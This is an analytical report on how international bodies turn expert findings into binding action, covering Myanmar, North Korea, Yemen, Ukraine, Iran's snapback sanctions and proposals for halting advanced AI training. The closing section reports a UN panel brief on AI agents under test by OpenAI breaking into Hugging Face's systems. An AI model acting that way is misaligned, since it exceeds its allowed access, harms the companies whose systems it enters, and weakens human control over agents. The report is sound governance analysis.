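Myanmar has no veto, but it has been able to rely on China and Russia. The Security Council discussed the ICJ's interim order behind closed doors in February 2020 but could not agree even on a statement, because China and Vietnam objected. That order required Myanmar only to refrain from genocide, preserve evidence and report to the court. China seems unlikely to accept sanctions that would force Myanmar to prosecute its own president, although the judgment may make defending him more embarrassing. A veto would also lead to a debate in the General Assembly.

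Other governments can put pressure on Myanmar without the Council, as Britain has done with sanctions. Antonia Mulvey, who heads the human rights group Legal Action Worldwide, wants all countries to review their trade with Myanmar, including sales of arms and jet fuel. Under the ICJ's statute, a judgment binds only the parties to the case, so Mulvey overstated its reach when she told WGCU that this one binds every state that has ratified the Genocide Convention.

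Other states also have a duty under the convention to prevent genocide when they know of a serious risk and can influence those responsible. In 2007 the court found that Serbia had breached this duty over Srebrenica, even though it had not committed the genocide. A government that supplies Myanmar's air force could face a similar claim if it ignored a serious risk of new genocidal acts and had accepted the court's jurisdiction. China's reservation to Article IX protects it from such a case, but Russia withdrew its reservation in 1989.

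The Security Council was expected to meet on 7 December 2026. No member can veto a discussion of the judgment there, but China or Russia could veto any measures against Myanmar.

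## North Korea, Yemen and Ukraine: findings without a referral vote

The Security Council has never voted on referring North Korea, Yemen or Ukraine to the ICC, although UN investigators have reported grave crimes in all three countries. China and Russia were almost certain to veto a referral of North Korea, so nobody proposed one. The United States, the United Kingdom and France were selling weapons to one of the accused sides in Yemen, and the Human Rights Council ended the inquiry there in 2021. Russia could have vetoed any referral over its invasion of Ukraine, but ICC member states referred the situation themselves within a week of the invasion, before the UN had set up a commission on the war.

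### North Korea: on the agenda but never referred

The commission of inquiry on North Korea, led by the retired Australian judge Michael Kirby, reported in February 2014. North Korea had refused to let it in, so it interviewed more than 200 people abroad and heard over 80 witnesses in public. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the state was committing crimes against humanity, under policies its top leaders had set. It estimated that 80,000 to 120,000 people were in political prison camps and hundreds of thousands had died in them over the years.

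The commission asked the Security Council to refer the situation to the ICC, which North Korea has never joined. Most people who flee the country cross into China, which isn't a member either. The court therefore could not claim jurisdiction on the basis it later used for the deportation of the Rohingya to Bangladesh, a member state.

Supporters of a referral went to the General Assembly first. In its human rights committee in November 2014, Cuba proposed replacing the draft resolution's passages about the Security Council with a call for a new cooperative approach. The committee rejected this by 77 votes to 40, with 50 abstentions, according to Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events*. North Korea then wrote to the Security Council that American hostility left it no reason to hold back from another nuclear test.

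On 18 December the full Assembly adopted resolution 69/188 by 116 votes to 20, with 53 abstentions. It sent the commission's report to the Security Council and encouraged the Council to consider a referral and targeted sanctions on those most responsible. The Assembly could do little more than encourage these measures, because both require a Chapter VII decision, as Sievers and Daws explain in *Procedural vote on new DPRK agenda item* (2015).

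Ten members of the Security Council had already asked on 5 December to put the situation in North Korea on its agenda, separately from the nuclear programme, which the Council had been discussing since 2006. China objected, so the Council voted on the agenda on 22 December. Eleven members voted in favour, China and Russia voted against, and Chad and Nigeria abstained. The question was procedural, so no veto applied. The Council had put Zimbabwe on its agenda in the same way in 2005, and Myanmar in 2006.

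China's representative argued that human rights were not the Security Council's business and that a debate could raise tensions, but did not deny that large-scale violations were taking place. Australia's ambassador replied that abuses on this scale threatened peace in the region. Argentina voted for the item but said that it lay outside the Council's mandate and should not set a precedent, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Divided Vote, Puts Democratic People’s Republic of Korea’s Situation*. Chad urged caution because North Korea denied the findings and few outside observers had been able to check them. That was a reasonable worry about acting on a commission's report alone, but North Korea could have addressed it by letting observers in.

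The American ambassador, Samantha Power, who had defended holding the Syria vote even though it was sure to fail, asked the Council only to "consider" a referral, and no government submitted a draft. The vetoes on Syria had probably removed any doubt that a referral would fail. North Korea had also given some hope of progress by talking to Japan about Japanese citizens it had abducted and indicating that it might let the UN's special rapporteur visit. Ivan Šimonović, the UN official who presented the commission's findings, advised the Council to watch over the coming months whether such contacts led to real change. As of December 2025, North Korea had not admitted the special rapporteur.

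Putting North Korea on the agenda gave UN officials a place to report in public, but support for the meetings soon shrank. China and Russia could not veto the meetings, which needed nine votes to go ahead. When China demanded another vote in December 2015, the item passed with exactly nine, as Angola and Venezuela joined China and Russia in opposing it (Security Council Report, *S/PV.7575*). In 2018 the United States gave up on holding a meeting because it could not find nine votes. The Council held no public meeting on the subject between December 2017 and August 2023.

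The UN General Assembly has kept encouraging the Security Council to consider a referral, and did so again in *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), eleven years after its first request.

### North Korea's evidence repository

The UN human rights office opened a branch in Seoul in June 2015, as the commission had recommended. In 2016 the Human Rights Council asked for independent experts to study how to hold North Korean officials accountable. The High Commissioner appointed Sonja Biserko, who had served on the commission, and the Bangladeshi lawyer Sara Hossain. Human Rights Watch (2017) reported that the Council followed their advice in March 2017 and decided to strengthen the Seoul office and set up a central repository of evidence for future trials.

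The repository is part of the human rights office, whereas the Syria and Myanmar mechanisms are separate bodies. Legal experts assess the material and plan how prosecutors might later use it, but unlike the mechanisms, they have no mandate to build case files on individual suspects. For a review of the ten years since the commission's report, OHCHR (2025) interviewed 314 victims and witnesses who had left North Korea, and stored everything it received in the repository. Earlier that year, the office reported that the repository had doubled in size and that there had been "no significant movement" towards criminal accountability in two years.

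The review found that human rights in North Korea had not improved overall since 2014 and had in many respects worsened. The government had not carried out most of the commission's 19 recommendations to it. Since 2020 it had passed laws against foreign culture and "reactionary thought" that allow the death penalty. An ICC referral might not have prevented any of this, since the court's investigators could not have entered the country or arrested anyone there.

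According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, has urged states to refer North Korea to the ICC and to prosecute suspects in their own courts with evidence from the repository. National trials will be harder to arrange than they were for Syria, because North Korean camp commanders rarely emigrate. A witness would probably be most likely to recognise a commander in South Korea, where most escapees settle.

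On a visit to Seoul in May 2026, Türk called for accountability "in all its forms, including non-judicial forms" (UN Geneva, 2026). Non-judicial forms can include official records of what happened and reparations for survivors, neither of which needs a defendant in custody. The UN Human Rights Council has asked his office for a full report on ways to take this work further, due at its 64th session in early 2027. In *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2026), adopted without a vote, the Council also asked the Secretary-General for enough money to support the repository.

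### Yemen: a majority closes the inquiry

In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition intervened in Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement that had taken the capital. The Human Rights Council created a Group of Eminent Experts in 2017 to investigate violations by all sides. In its first report, in 2018, the group described possible war crimes by the coalition, the Yemeni government and the Houthis.

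In September 2020 the experts called on the Security Council to refer the situation in Yemen to the ICC, which the country has not joined. They also supported a new body to collect evidence for criminal trials, like the mechanisms for Syria and Myanmar. States acted on neither proposal. The United States, Britain and France were all selling arms to coalition members, and the experts had warned that suppliers might share legal responsibility for violations. A referral could have led the court to investigate air strikes that used Western bombs, and perhaps the officials who had approved the sales. This probably explains why none of the three governments proposed a referral, although Britain and France supported the inquiry. Russia and China didn't propose one either.

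The experts needed the Human Rights Council to renew their mandate, which it did in October 2020 by 22 votes to 12, with 12 abstentions. A year later the Netherlands proposed a two-year extension, which was less than human rights groups wanted. The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation, had joined others in asking for a longer mandate and a mechanism for criminal evidence, according to its *Yemen* (2021).

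Bahrain, a member of the coalition, called for a vote on 7 October 2021. Its ambassador claimed that the experts had "contributed to misinformation on the ground". Eighteen states voted to extend the inquiry, 21 voted against, seven abstained and Ukraine's delegation was absent, according to Gulf News' *UN Human Rights Council ends Yemen war crimes probe*. The draft resolution was the first the Human Rights Council had rejected since its founding in 2006.

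Saudi Arabia had no vote because it had failed to win a seat in 2020, so it needed other governments to defeat the draft. Amnesty International's *Yemen* (2021) accused Saudi Arabia, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and other coalition members of devoting their energy to ending the investigation. An article by the AFP news agency in Daily Sabah (2021) reported that other organisations had complained of "intense Saudi arm-twisting".

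In December 2021, the Guardian reported, citing unnamed sources, that Saudi Arabia had threatened to make it harder for Indonesians to travel to Mecca if their government did not oppose the resolution. It also reported that Togo had announced, around the time of the vote, that it would open an embassy in Riyadh and receive Saudi money for counter-terrorism. Both Indonesia and Togo had abstained in 2020 and voted against the inquiry in 2021. A threat over pilgrimages would put strong pressure on the country with the world's largest Muslim population, but the public evidence does not prove that it changed Indonesia's vote.

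The Human Rights Council's membership contributed to the result, as did lobbying. China, Russia and Cuba, which often oppose investigations of individual countries, had joined in January 2021, and all three voted against the extension. With a different membership, Saudi Arabia would have had to win over more states.

The mandate's expiry date also mattered because the Yemen experts, unlike the Syria mechanism, needed a new simple majority for each renewal. Their opponents could end the inquiry by defeating the next renewal, without passing a resolution of their own. The decision also spared the Houthis further scrutiny by the experts, who had accused them of shelling civilians, laying landmines and recruiting children.

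### Ukraine: member states go to the ICC

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council draft deploring it the next day. By 2 March, 39 ICC member states had referred the situation to the court, and the prosecutor, Karim Khan, opened an investigation. The Human Rights Council created its commission of inquiry on Ukraine only on 4 March, so the commission's findings cannot have caused the referral. Governments had other information, including extensive news coverage of the war, and the prosecutor's office had already concluded in 2020 that there was a reasonable basis to investigate earlier crimes in Crimea and eastern Ukraine.

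Neither Russia nor Ukraine was a member of the court in 2022, but Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction by declaration, first for a few months of 2013 and 2014 and then, in 2015, with no end date. Its acceptance covered crimes on Ukrainian territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. Khan had announced on 28 February that he would ask the judges for permission to investigate, and the member states' referral let him skip that step.

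ICC members could not have done the same for North Korea or Yemen, because neither country had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

On 17 March 2023 the judges issued arrest warrants for President Vladimir Putin and Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights. They found reasonable grounds to believe that both were responsible for the unlawful deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. The day before, the UN commission had published a report concluding that the deportations it had examined were war crimes. Khan had applied for the warrants on 22 February, so that report did not prompt them either. The commission's work supports the court's case because investigators with a separate mandate reached a similar conclusion, but states and the prosecutor had acted first.

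### Why nobody has arrested Putin

ICC members are obliged to arrest Putin if he enters their territory, even while he is president. The warrant has restricted his travel. In August 2023 he stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg, where South Africa would have had to arrest him. Most of his foreign trips have been to states outside the court.

Mongolia, an ICC member, received Vladimir Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him. The following month the court's judges found that Mongolia had broken its obligations and reported it to the assembly of member states. The judges had been able to report al-Bashir's hosts to the Security Council because the Council had referred Darfur to the court. The Council has not referred Ukraine, so the judges can report such cases only to the assembly, which can put political pressure on a government but cannot impose sanctions.

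Tajikistan received Putin in October 2025 and again in November 2026. It declined to arrest him on the ground that he had immunity, according to the Russian tabloid Pravda.Ru (*Tajikistan Requests Withdrawal From International Criminal Court After Putin Visit*, 2026). On 23 November 2026 the government announced that it had withdrawn from the ICC with effect from 20 November, a day when Putin was in the country (The Asian Age's *Tajikistan Announces ICC Exit on Day of Putin’s Visit*, 2026). But a withdrawal takes effect a year after the state gives notice, so Tajikistan still had a duty to arrest him and will have one until November 2027. Hungary's parliament, by contrast, cancelled a withdrawal that was due to take effect in June 2026.

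In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced nine ICC officials in their absence to prison terms of three and a half to 15 years. Khan received the longest. UA.News' *Russia is demanding that the Netherlands extradite the ICC officials* reports that Russia has since asked the Netherlands to extradite them.

The United States imposed new sanctions on the ICC in October 2026 (Sukhov, *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the ICJ ruled against Myanmar, Putin, Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that warned the ICC against "abusing its jurisdiction" (Meduza, *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction.’*, 2026). They also said they wanted to protect the immunity of state officials. Each of the three governments can veto Security Council action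 to help the court make arrests, but the warrant for Putin remains in force unless the court's judges cancel it.

### A tribunal for the invasion itself

The ICC can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but it cannot try them for aggression, the crime of planning or launching an unlawful war. Its founding treaty bars it from trying nationals of non-member states for aggression unless the Security Council refers the situation, and Russia would veto a referral. In July 2025, ICC members discussed an amendment to remove this restriction but postponed the decision until 2029.

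Ukraine and its supporters therefore created the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022 and is separate from the European Union. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the agreement in Strasbourg on 25 June 2025. The tribunal's authority comes from Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory, so it does not need the Security Council's approval. It will focus on the political and military leaders who bear the greatest responsibility for the war.

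In May 2026, 34 members of the Council of Europe, together with the European Union, Australia and Costa Rica, backed an agreement on the committee that will fund and oversee the tribunal, according to the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for Ukraine*. At least 16 participants must complete their domestic procedures before it can begin work. Ukraine became the tenth to do so on 25 November, when 293 members of its parliament voted to join. The Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* reports that 39 participants had by then declared their intention to take part. The tribunal will sit in The Hague and should start operating in 2027. The European Union has set aside 10 million euros for the preparations.

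The tribunal cannot try Putin while he is president. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026) explains that the statute protects a serving head of state, head of government and foreign minister from trial, but prosecutors can investigate them and prepare a case for when they leave office. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, also wants the tribunal to try Sergei Shoigu, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, who directed the invasion. Their posts don't carry this protection, and the statute allows trials in the defendant's absence, so the tribunal could convict them years before it can try Putin.

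This limit reflects a dispute about what kind of court the tribunal is. A serving president has immunity before foreign national courts but not before the ICC. The Special Tribunal falls between the two, because it uses Ukraine's jurisdiction but has the support of many states. Ignoring immunity would have allowed an earlier trial of Putin, but it would also have given Russia a serious legal objection and worried governments whose own leaders might face a similar court. The compromise makes a judgment easier to defend, but it means that Putin, the main suspect, cannot be tried for now.

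Arinze-Onyia asks in *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?* (2026) how such an exceptional tribunal can gain enough legitimacy to try international crimes. He compares it with the court in Senegal that convicted Chad's former president Hissène Habré in 2016. The African Union supported that court. Habré had been out of power since 1990 and was living in Senegal, so the judges did not have to deal with a sitting president or wait for another government to surrender him. The Special Tribunal's participants are mostly European governments that have supported Ukraine in the war, which makes it easier for Russia to dismiss the tribunal as a court run by its opponents. More members from Africa, Asia and Latin America would weaken that criticism, but they would not help the tribunal arrest suspects who stay in Russia.

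## Iran's nuclear programme: sanctions that a veto could not stop

UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme returned on 27 September 2025, after nearly ten years, although Russia and China opposed them and can veto Security Council resolutions. Under a procedure called snapback, the sanctions returned automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Snapback comes from arms control and involves no commission of inquiry, but it is relevant to AI because it let a binding order take effect against the wishes of two permanent members. Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions are in force.

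### The ordinary route

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections, known as safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked organisation in Vienna, check whether a state has declared all its nuclear material and whether the material is still where it should be. Unlike a commission's investigators, they have a treaty right of access, though a government can still turn them away.

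If the inspectors find a serious problem, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board decides by majority vote whether the state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. It can find a state non-compliant for hiding material or keeping inspectors out, even if the state is not building a bomb. The Board can then report the state to the Security Council, where sanctions can be vetoed, as the Syria referral was in 2014.

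The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Iran refused, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted for all of these resolutions.

North Korea had met a much weaker response. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and the Board reported it to the Council a month later with no votes against. The Council discussed the matter in April but could not agree even on a statement, mainly because China objected. The Council first imposed Chapter VII sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea's breach was arguably graver than Iran's, but China was less willing to act against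 North Korea.

### How snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted closer inspections and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. According to Just Security, the negotiators worried that if Iran broke the deal after the sanctions were gone, any permanent member of the Security Council could veto new ones. To address this, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015.

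A government with a complaint was supposed to take it first to a joint commission of the deal's parties. Either side could also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion. If the complaint remained unresolved, any state still in the deal could notify the Security Council of an issue it believed was "significant non-performance".

The notification started a 30-day period in which the Council had to vote on a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the old resolutions applied again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

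If France made the complaint and the other fourteen members all wanted the sanctions relief to continue, France could veto the draft resolution extending that relief, and the sanctions would return. Under the ordinary procedure, China alone could block new sanctions even if the other fourteen members wanted them.

The old resolutions ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment, so snapback could restore that binding requirement as well as the penalties for ignoring it. They also froze assets and restricted trade in nuclear and missile technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) notes that the restrictions on conventional arms were not directly connected to the nuclear programme but were part of the pressure on Iran to comply.

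Russia and China probably accepted the arrangement because they had already voted for these sanctions and snapback could not add new ones. Without a deal, the sanctions would have stayed in place. The snapback power would also expire on 18 October 2025, when the Council was due to stop considering Iran's nuclear programme.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. In August 2020 his government notified the Council that it was starting the 30-day process (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, 2020, *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*). It argued in a legal paper, published as a Council document (United Nations, 2020), that resolution 2231 named the United States as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change this.

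Most Council members, including Britain and France, replied that the United States was no longer a participant in the deal because it had left. The Council's president declined to act on the notification. The United States declared in September 2020 that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Snapback could bypass a veto, but other states still had to accept that the state invoking it was entitled to do so.

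### The votes of September 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States reimposed its own sanctions. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The deal's limit was 3.67 per cent, and bombs generally need about 90 per cent. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not cooperated with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

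France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran let inspectors return, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Russia cited this as progress towards the European conditions, but France said Iran still would not take concrete steps.

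As Council president, South Korea submitted the required draft, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes.

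Snapback was still decisive because Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution imposing new sanctions, even if all nine opponents of the draft had supported it and given it just enough votes to pass.

Russia and China then proposed extending resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the Council rejected this on 26 September, again by nine votes to four with two abstentions. The sanctions returned the following evening.

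### Was the procedure valid?

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." He had earlier called the three European states "chronic violators" of the deal. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Europeans had failed to keep their own commitments and that any attempt to revive the sanctions was "null and void". The British representative replied that resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant.

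The wording supports the British view. It does not require the complaining state to have kept all its own promises, and the three governments, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. But the objection has some basis in general international law. The ICJ wrote in a 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. Iran could argue that the Europeans had not delivered the economic benefits they promised. The sides also disagreed about whether the Europeans had completed the deal's complaints procedure, which they had started in January 2020.

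No court has decided the question. The European case seems stronger because the Council had written a specific procedure into a binding resolution and the Europeans followed its steps. Russia and China still act as if resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the Iranian nuclear issue came off the Council's agenda with it.

### Sanctions without a working committee

The European Union reimposed its corresponding measures within two days. In June 2026 France, Britain, the United States, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on every UN member to apply the sanctions fully, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Russia and China do not recognise any duty to do so. Iran can therefore continue to trade with both countries, including China, its main oil customer, without either government enforcing the UN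 restrictions.

The Council's committee for the Iran sanctions is supposed to investigate violations and advise governments. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reported in September 2026 that the committee had not met in the year since its return. The dispute over the sanctions also prevented the Council from agreeing on who would lead its committees in 2026, a deadlock that had lasted a record eight months by August (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates the UN proposed for the panel of experts that supports the Iran committee.

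On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said the committee was illegitimate because the old resolutions had never come back into force, according to Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*. Britain's representative answered that the sanctions still bound every UN member, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

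She was right if snapback was valid, but snapback protected only the sanctions from a veto. Appointing experts and renewing their mandate required ordinary decisions, which Russia and China could block, as Russia had done to end the inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria. The United States has since sought a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Eleven governments formed such a body to monitor sanctions on North Korea in 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had been doing so. Such a body can publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China can dismiss it as the work of their opponents.

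### An allegation instead of a finding

Resolution 2231 asked the IAEA's director general to report at any time if he had "reasonable grounds to believe" there was an issue of concern, according to the United Nations. UN commissions use the same standard, but snapback did not depend on such a report. The Council required only that a participant believe Iran's breach was significant. Nobody independent had to confirm the breach, and the resolution set no standard for proving it.

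This made the procedure quick and hard to obstruct. Requiring a new vote by the IAEA's Board would have given Iran's supporters another chance to delay. But the governments that triggered snapback were also parties to the dispute, and the states that had to apply the sanctions received no neutral ruling on whether the breach was serious enough. The allegation in 2025 was well founded, since France could cite a series of IAEA reports and Iran had openly enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limit.

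An independent finding would probably not have persuaded Russia and China. When the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in September 2026, they and Iran said in a joint statement that this decision, too, lacked a legal basis. A finding might have mattered more to undecided governments, which have to decide how strictly to inspect cargo or freeze accounts.

### What the sanctions did to the programme

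Iran had only a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the Security Council first ordered it to stop enrichment in 2006. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000. The UN sanctions helped push Iran towards negotiations, though American and European restrictions on its oil and banks did more economic damage. Iran first cut back its programme under an interim agreement of November 2013, when it stopped enriching to 20 per cent. It cut back much further under the 2015 deal, which let it keep some enrichment.

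The effect of the sanctions' return is harder to measure because Israel and the United States had bombed the main enrichment sites three months earlier. If enrichment has stopped, the bombing is a more likely reason than the sanctions. On 20 November 2025 Iran ended the Cairo agreement on inspections. A new war broke out on 28 February 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final settlement, but Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's summary of an IAEA report.

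On 9 September 2026, the Board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. In a procedural vote on 27 October, the Council agreed to meet on Iran despite Russian and Chinese opposition. At the meeting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran to give his inspectors information and access (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). New sanctions could again be vetoed, because snapback had expired.

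Iran argues that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, and that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible. The danger is real, but Grossi told the Council that Iran was also withholding access to facilities that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on 13 November the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. Nearly fourteen months after the order to stop enriching came back into force, the inspectors did not know whether Iran was obeying it or where the 60 per cent uranium was.

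## Would an AI finding lead to a binding halt?

As of December 2026, no expert body's finding can stop the training of an advanced AI model. A United Nations panel can report on risks but has no power over companies. The United States and China have agreed to hold talks, and six American companies have promised to have their safety controls audited. The European Union can keep a model off its own market, but it cannot switch off a data centre in Texas or Guizhou. Training a "frontier" model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so a halt would have to come much faster than most responses to the findings on Darfur, Syria and Myanmar.

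### What exists in December 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a commission of inquiry on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research and write reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

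The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that by the time the evidence on an AI risk is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September it published a brief on a single incident, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) being tested by the AI developer OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans could keep more capable agents under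 control.

The panel can therefore make findings, even about one company's conduct. But it has no right to enter a laboratory or demand records, and it cannot order a halt.

The dialogue between the United States and China can do neither. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump had said that week he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is". He changed his position after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin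 but offers few results* (2026).

Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither measure limits the training of AI models. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

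In the United States, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Each company promised to monitor its models during training, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

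An auditor under the accord could find that a company's controls had failed, but only the company could decide to stop training. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In early December the companies promised to hire their auditors by the end of the year, and the oversight committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026)). The government's review of models before release is also voluntary, under an executive order Trump signed in June (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)).

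The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel that can formally alert the European Commission if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then evaluate the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

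Here an expert warning can lead to a binding restriction without a vote that China or the United States could veto. But the restriction covers only access to the European market, so a company could finish training a model in Texas, keep it out of Europe and use it internally to develop the next one.

### Who would decide under the proposed agreements

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most detailed proposals for a halt, a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute, a Californian group, wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Governments would have to register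 and monitor groups of more than about 16 advanced chips.

MIRI's draft agreement already bans training runs above a set limit, so halting one requires neither a vote nor an expert finding that the particular model is dangerous. If a state breaks the ban or stays outside the agreement, other members can respond on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, they should first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project, seize its chips or use military force against its hardware.

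This gets around the veto, but it is very risky. "Credible evidence" is not obviously a stricter test than a UN commission's "reasonable grounds", and the draft would let a state use it to justify attacking a data centre. The threat of attack might work against a small country. But an attack on the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers, so each would have good reason to doubt that the other would carry out the threat.

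Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a more flexible treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers using more than a certain amount of computing would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

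This comes closest to an expert finding with binding consequences. The result would depend on the network's voting rule. If a pause required unanimity, the institute from the developer's own country could block it. If a majority could decide, the United States or China might refuse to join, or ignore an adverse vote. The institutes are also part of their governments, so their staff might find it hard to rule against a national champion.

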